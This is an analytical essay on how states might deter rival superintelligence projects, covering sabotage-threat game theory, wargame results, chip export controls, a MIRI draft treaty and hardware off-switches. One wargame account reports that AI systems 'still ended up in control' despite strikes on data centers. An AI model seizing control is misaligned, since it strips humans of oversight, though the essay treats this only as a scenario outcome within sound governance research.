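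Taken literally, the criticism is wrong. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, options and payoffs has at least one equilibrium, though the players may have to choose at random. The proof doesn't cover infinite payoffs, but they imply, absurdly, that a state should accept any risk for the slightest chance of winning. If pursuing superintelligence were always the better choice for both sides, both pursuing it would be an equilibrium.

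The critics are right, however, that restraint may not be one of the equilibria. It is one only if the threatening state prefers attacking to doing nothing and the other state prefers holding back to being attacked. Suppose an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 20 but averts harm of 100 if it succeeds. The attacker then prefers to attack only if s, the chance of success, is above 20%. Suppose also that the other state would gain 100 if its project survived the attack and lose 100 if it didn't. Deterring that state requires s to be above 50%.

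| Chance that sabotage works | Does the rival attack? | Does the state start its project? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | No | Yes |
| 20% to 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 50% | It would | No |

MAIM's supporters expect the situation in the last row, while Root's first game resembles the middle row. Better sabotage can make matters worse before it improves them, because a state that raised its chance of success from 10% to 40% would start launching attacks, but its rival would still go ahead with the project.

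Heavier punishment doesn't fully solve this. If it raised the loss from failure to 400, a 20% chance of success would be enough to deter the rival. But a bigger attack would also bring more retaliation. If the attacker lost 60 as a result, it would need a 60% chance of success for the attack to be worthwhile. Between 20% and 60%, the threat would deter the rival if the rival believed it, but the rival would have good reason not to.

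The threat might also make a state more reckless. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can. In the example above, a 60% chance of sabotage makes the project worth −20, so the state holds back. Suppose rushing would cut that chance to 30%, but a rushed project that reached completion would have a 20% chance of ending in an accident, worth −100 to the state. The project would then be worth 12, so the state would go ahead.

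A stable standoff is possible, but only if sabotage is likely to work, both sides know that, and the threatened state has no quick way to finish first.

### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

The models assume that governments calculate their moves, while tabletop exercises let people argue, bluff and misunderstand each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the largest published collection of such exercises, 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024.

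Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams representing the United States, China and two technology companies. On each two-year turn, a team chose two policy actions and decided how to allocate its research effort, and it could keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decided what happened next, often by rolling dice.

In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI in the game. The attacking players tended to feel justified because, without an agreement to protect their independence, they saw the leader's AI as a threat to their survival. This supports the claim that fear would lead states to consider sabotage. But the leaders kept going until their rivals attacked, so fear of an attack had not deterred them.

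Espionage was even more common than attacks. Late in the game, one side often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft could transform the race. The facilitators had the impression that building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up armed forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. This is some evidence that the cyberattack capabilities MAIM's supporters recommend would carry their own risks.

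In about a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because it needed compute, and this led to an invasion to seize TSMC's factories. Losing those factories set Western companies back significantly but didn't stop them, and it made the world less stable.

Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in private whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. However, the players knew the game would soon be over. Game theory predicts more cheating when everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody can punish a cheat afterwards. Real governments don't have a known last round, unless they expect superintelligence to end the contest.

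The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the study. They filled in a post-game form about what had happened for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players already worked on AI risk or were training to. The patterns are useful as a list of things that could go wrong, but they can't show how often real governments would behave this way.

### Projects that sabotage slowed but did not stop

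Abecassis reports a similar pattern from two other exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both projects slowed but continued, and the result was fairly stable. In April 2025, he wrote for MIRI that he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admitted his sample was small.

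This matches the middle row of the table above, in which sabotage is worth attempting but too weak to deter. But it is poor evidence that sabotage is weak in reality, because the organisers of an exercise decide how much damage an attack does. An exercise can show how players respond to that damage, and in these games they put up with it.

One player's account of two further exercises suggests that it matters which state asks for restraint. In one, the United States led a push for a pause, and the pause succeeded. In the other, the Chinese side was competent and very worried about superintelligence, but it had little to offer a United States that was ahead in compute and unwilling to stop. Missiles destroyed many of the world's data centers, but AI systems still ended up in control. The strikes also made Taiwan more important, because each month's new chips were now a larger share of the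 total.

These were only two games, and their scenarios differed. In the second, China also had just nine months before superintelligence arrived, and another participant thought China could have won a deal by acting more boldly from the start.

### How advisers judged a Chinese project

RAND has run hundreds of games about AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In one scenario, which it ran six times, players advised the US president on a report that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. On the second turn, they learned that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted government support.

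In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' recommendations depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

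The players in the exercise were all advisers to the same president and looked at the same reports. The game-theory models treat each country as a single player that knows what it wants, and the RAND study of racing assumes that both countries agree about the danger. A real government might be too divided for a foreign rival to predict how it would respond to a threat. The players in the exercise also had to judge whether technical claims from China and the American company were true, and they wanted Washington to be able to assess such claims quickly.

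Six games with selected players can't show how a real president would decide. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that much of the value of a wargame played only once or twice lies in how and why players made their choices. By that standard, the reasons players gave for confronting China are more informative than the number who favoured it.

None of these exercises compared games in which a state publicly threatened sabotage with otherwise identical games in which it didn't. That comparison would test MAIM more directly, but it would take many games. If organisers split 43 games evenly between the two versions, and the threat cut the share of games with a reckless project from a half to a quarter, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. A programme that has already run hundreds of games could run a larger test, though it would have to keep the scenario the same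 and assign players to the two versions at random.

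## Sabotage threats compared with chip-based enforcement

A government that fears a rival's AI project can withhold chips from it or threaten to sabotage it. The table compares the two tools. Its entries for chip controls assume that the rival still needs to import chips.

| | Chip controls | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What it denies | New chips, and the parts and machines to make them | A working project, including its data centers and training runs |
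| Speed | Almost no effect at first, growing over months and years | Days if the attacker has prepared, fading as the owner rebuilds |
| Reversibility | High, because the supplier can resume sales | Low for missiles, higher for some cyberattacks |
| Small steps | Easy, by type of chip, quantity or buyer | Possible with cyberattacks, but missiles are a big jump |
| Cost to the enforcer | Lost sales for as long as the controls last | Little if the threat works, possibly a war if it fails |
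| Evidence needed | Suspicion of a whole country is enough | Good evidence about a particular project |
| Risk of war | Low | Low for spying, high for missiles |
| Who can use it | The few governments that control the supply chain | Any state with good hackers or long-range weapons |
| How long it lasts | Until the rival makes enough good chips | Until the rival protects or hides its projects |

The biggest practical difference is how sure a government must be before it acts. The earlier rule for deciding whether an attack is worthwhile also applies to embargoes. Suppose stopping a dangerous project would avert harm of 100. An attack that does harm of 30 and works half the time is worthwhile only if the government is more than 60% sure that the project is dangerous. Refusing to sell chips might do harm of 2 and work only a quarter of the time, in which case the government need only be more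 than 8% sure. The US government can therefore restrict sales to all of China without identifying a specific dangerous project.

Mistakes are also easier to correct with chip controls. The US reversed its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 within three months, but it could not have reversed a missile strike. A supplier can also offer to resume chip sales as a reward for restraint, while a state that threatens sabotage can offer only to leave the rival alone.

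Sabotage has the advantage when time is short. Destroying the chips a rival is using sets it back at once, as the earlier calculations showed, while stopping deliveries takes months to have much effect. An embargo would not help a government that learned of a dangerous project a few weeks before it was finished.

More states can also use sabotage than chip controls. Only the United States and a few of its partners can cut off a rival's advanced chips, but Russia could attack a data center. This should worry the United States more than China, which has far fewer data centers.

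### An undeclared cluster of home-made chips

Suppose spies discover 100,000 H100-equivalents at a secret site in a state that makes its own chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a site this big would be hard to hide. If each chip ran at half of an H100's theoretical maximum speed, as they assume, the cluster could do 10^25 arithmetic operations in a little over a day. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). A training run of 10^27 operations would take the cluster about four months.

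In the first few days, chip controls would have no effect on the cluster. Foreign governments could stop selling chips to the state and cut off any that it rented abroad, but the 100,000 chips at the secret site would keep running. Hackers who already had access might be able to halt the work, and missiles could destroy the building. But at this point the attacker would know only that the site existed, not whether it was training a dangerous model or doing something harmless, such as forecasting weather for the military.

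After a few months, the attacker would know more, and the largest training run might be nearly finished. If missiles then destroyed the site, the owner could replace the chips quickly, because Huawei could make another 100,000 H100-equivalents in about six weeks at its estimated rate of output for 2026. The owner would also need somewhere to put them, but it could take over part of a commercial data center while it rebuilt.

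The effect of an embargo over the same period depends on how much the state still imports. The table shows how many months behind the state would fall if it lost all the new compute that depended on foreign chips, parts or machines, again assuming that compute doubles every nine months.

| Share of new compute that depends on imports | 9 months later | 18 months later | 27 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
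| 90% | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chip leverage therefore fades gradually as the state replaces imports. If the state still imported half of the chips it needed, an embargo would delay it about as much as a moderately successful attack. By the time it imported only a tenth, an embargo would hardly matter.

Over several years, neither tool would restrain this state unless its government changed its mind. It might still need foreign machines to make its next generation of chips, so an embargo could limit their quality. An attacker could delay it longer by bombing its chip plants or hitting new data centers as they opened, but that would be war, and the state would have had years to move its most important work underground.

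### Whether one tool can replace the other

A threat of sabotage works better while the rival is short of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each state can detect and stop a dangerous project within its rival's "breakout time", the time the rival would need to secretly exceed the permitted level.

Breakout time depends on the number of chips. The training run that takes four months on 100,000 H100s would take more than three years on 10,000 and 12 days on a million. If a government needs three months to notice a project, check the evidence and decide, it can threaten a rival with 100,000 spare chips but not one with a million, which would finish the run first. Better algorithms shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds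 each year, which would cut the four months to about six weeks after one year.

A state that turned to sabotage because its embargo no longer worked would therefore be threatening a rival that had more chips and more sites, and there would be less time between the first warning and the finished system.

Export controls do less to make chips easier to count. An embargo should leave fewer places to look, but it also encourages smuggling, which leaves no public records. A chip that Nvidia sells under licence to a known data center is easier to find than one that reached China through a front company. If the US government cared mainly about knowing where China's compute was, it might do better to allow some sales on condition that it could track the chips.

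When a rival starts making its own chips, its chip plants become targets, but they are awkward to attack. MAIM's supporters want data centers to be far from cities, but chip plants are harder to build in remote places because they need skilled workers and many suppliers. SMIC, Huawei's main chipmaker, is based in Shanghai. Chip plants often make processors for phones and other products too, so an attack on one would be harder to present as a limited strike against dangerous AI.

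An embargo also gives the rival a reason to build those plants. Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that American control over chips worries even allies, and cites Europe's efforts to depend less on American technology. But wanting independence is not enough to achieve it. The European Union committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, and is on course for 11.7%. China has more reason to try and has tried harder, but its efforts to build a chip industry began years before the 2022 controls. The controls probably made Chinese buyers more willing to accept inferior local chips, while making it harder for Chinese factories to improve them.

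Chip controls may also push China towards sabotage, and an embargo has led to an attack before. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months later, while it still had fuel. A chip embargo puts less time pressure on its target, because existing chips keep working, whereas a navy uses up its oil. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to build superintelligence and that they could not catch up, the embargo would be partly responsible for their position.

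### Red lines at chip plants and data centers

Researchers at MIRI want an agreement that combines sabotage threats with chip-based enforcement. It would use the physical red lines that Abecassis prefers, at chip plants and large concentrations of compute. MIRI accepts that drawing the line so much earlier than under MAIM would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues turned this idea into a draft agreement in November 2025. Scher and colleagues published it again in conference proceedings in July 2026, and MIRI had listed no newer version by late November. The United States and China would start the agreement and run it through an Executive Council, and other countries would join later. A technical body would do the monitoring.

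The draft sets limits on training and on chips:

| What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10^24 | Banned |
| A cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Must move to a declared, monitored site within 120 days |
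| A chip plant that inspectors cannot monitor | Must stop making AI chips |

These limits are very strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the computing that the draft would allow. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones of that size.

Chip controls would continue, and the United States and China would jointly decide who could buy chips. They would normally let members buy from each other and refuse non-members. Members would need the Council's unanimous approval to buy chipmaking machines, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a plant can keep making new ones after its owner leaves the agreement. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year.

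If the state with 100,000 secret chips had signed the agreement, it would already have broken it by keeping them at an undeclared site. The main advantage of a physical red line is that nobody has to prove what the chips are doing. Most alarms in the earlier example were false, but under the agreement, an inspector who found more than 16 H100s at an undeclared site would have found a violation.

Another member could then demand an explanation. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council called for an inspection, the state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, almost three times as many as the United States wanted in the 1963 test-ban talks.

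The cluster could pass the 10^24 limit in under three hours, and by the fifth day it could have done about 43 times the permitted amount of training. The procedure therefore can't stop a state from breaking the training limit. It relies on the limit being so low that a state could go far past it without reaching anything dangerous.

That safety margin would shrink as algorithms improved, so the draft also restricts research. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, then in about two and a half years a single chip could do what takes 16 today. Inspectors would then have to monitor personal computers. A later MIRI analysis suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall much faster, perhaps 60-fold a year.

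### Force as a last resort

If a member had credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, the draft's twelfth article, "Protective Actions", would let it sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

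An attacker would also have to limit harm to civilians and state publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It would have to stop once the danger was over, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each attack afterwards and could punish a member that had abused the right.

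This would make an attack easier to interpret than under MAIM. A state whose data center had been attacked would know that the attacker had publicly promised not to invade. Scher and colleagues wrote the threat into the text because they think clear consequences deter better than implied ones. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of sabotage threats and low under an international halt. These ratings are judgements, and they assume that the halt holds.

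The agreement is weakest when the United States or China breaks it. The Council decides by consensus, and at first those two countries are its only members. If China hid a cluster, it could block both an inspection and a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft doesn't require the Council's approval before an attack, so the United States could still act on its own intelligence. But it would then be in much the same position as under MAIM, except that China would have promised not to retaliate, and China might no longer feel bound by that promise.

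Countries that never signed would have made no such promise. MIRI argues that the agreement could still work without them, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip plants and cloud services could keep them from making much progress. This argument is reasonable for most countries but fails for one that makes its own chips, so China's membership matters more than almost any other country's.

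To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. But the draft acknowledges that withdrawal is hard to prevent in practice, and points out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. A state that had decided to race would have little reason to give up its chips first.

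Another problem has grown since the draft was written. The draft mainly restricts training, and it treats this as enough partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. If existing models can help design their successors, inspectors also have to check what those models are working on, which the draft says would be much more intrusive and might become impossible. Barnett and Scher suggest that states might have to delete such models, but think it would be difficult to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

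Some people would go further and destroy the chips. If no state had AI chips or plants to make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, giving others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips under supervision so that people can go on using today's AI, and they accept that this leaves a shorter breakout time.

Others would object that the agreement gives governments too much power, since it would put most AI chips under official supervision and track perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. The authors answer that a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it, which would be worse. That is persuasive if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be less persuaded, because the surveillance would start now and the danger may never arrive.

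Neither government is ready to sign, according to the paper, which proposes starting with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) is more hopeful that rivals can work together when they face a serious threat. Its examples include the Western Allies and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. But the longest of the seven alliances it lists lasted ten years, and the halt might have to last for decades. In most of those cases, an enemy army had also made the danger obvious. The danger from AI would come partly from the members' own companies, and many people in both countries would be making money from the technology.

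The essay also argues that deterrence alone may not be enough, because some leaders and companies may be so sure superintelligence will make them rich and powerful that no threat would deter them. Others would then have to physically prevent them from building it. An agreement limiting their access to chips might make this easier, but stopping a determined nuclear power would still depend on sabotage, which may only cause a delay.

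### Jointly held off-switches

If a chip could run only with other countries' permission, those countries could stop a project without attacking it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how manufacturers might build such a chip. It would run only if it had recently received a valid licence, and would stop by itself when the licence ran out. It would therefore stop even in a hidden, shielded building, where an off signal might never reach it.

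Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each of which would check licences separately and control a simple operation the chip needs. A circuit produces a random number, and whoever holds the secret key creates a licence that works only for that number, so the chip's owner can't reuse an old licence. To defeat the system, a thief would have to get past most of the circuits without breaking the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about half a percent of an H100.

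Several states could share control of the chips by each holding a key. If k out of n states have to sign each licence, then n − k + 1 of them can shut the chips down by refusing. With five states and three required signatures, any three could stop the chips, but no single state could. With only the United States and China, there is no middle option. Either one signature is enough, and each can keep its own chips running without the other's consent, or both have to sign, and each can turn off all the chips in both countries.

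Scher and colleagues mention a version of this in which American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's clusters. They left it out of the main text because it was stronger than they needed, though the draft lets the Council use remote shutdown if it can't verify that chips comply with the rules. Barnett and Scher ask what a politically acceptable form of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like, and a shared off-switch may be the closest proposal so far.

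Chip-based enforcement would avoid several of the problems with sabotage. Nobody would die, the owner could restart the chips if the alarm proved false, and states could begin by shutting down one site for a day. Because a state would risk little by refusing a signature, a rival would be more likely to believe the threat. The low risk also makes the switch easier to abuse. In a dispute over Taiwan, either government might turn off the other's chips to win concessions that had nothing to do with superintelligence. Neither would want its air defences to depend on chips the other could stop.

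A state that makes its own chips could also leave out the switch. Inspectors would need access to its plants, where Petrie suggests checking the designs and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. The sample could be small. If 10,000 of a million chips lacked a working switch, inspectors who examined 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors can check only the plants they know about. The owner of the secret cluster in the earlier case would presumably have made its chips without switches, and other states would again have to choose between negotiating and attacking.

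Existing chips would be a problem for years. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret, and another year or two to add them to existing chips. If the world's compute kept doubling every nine months, chips made before the controls were introduced would account for only about 6% of it after three years. But there would still be just as many of them, and a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the world's total.

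Petrie designed the switch mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and treats a government with physical possession of the chips as a harder case. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also says that protection against tampering by states needs more work. The keys would be a target too, because someone who stole enough of them could run chips without permission. Destroying all the keys could disable every chip that relied on them, which would be more effective sabotage than a missile strike.

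Congress is currently leaning against even a kill switch that Washington alone would control. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to report their location. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft doesn't require kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Kellerman warns that an American-controlled switch would give other countries another reason to buy or build chips without one. A shared switch would reduce their fear of American control, but Congress would first have to accept that Beijing could turn off American data centers.
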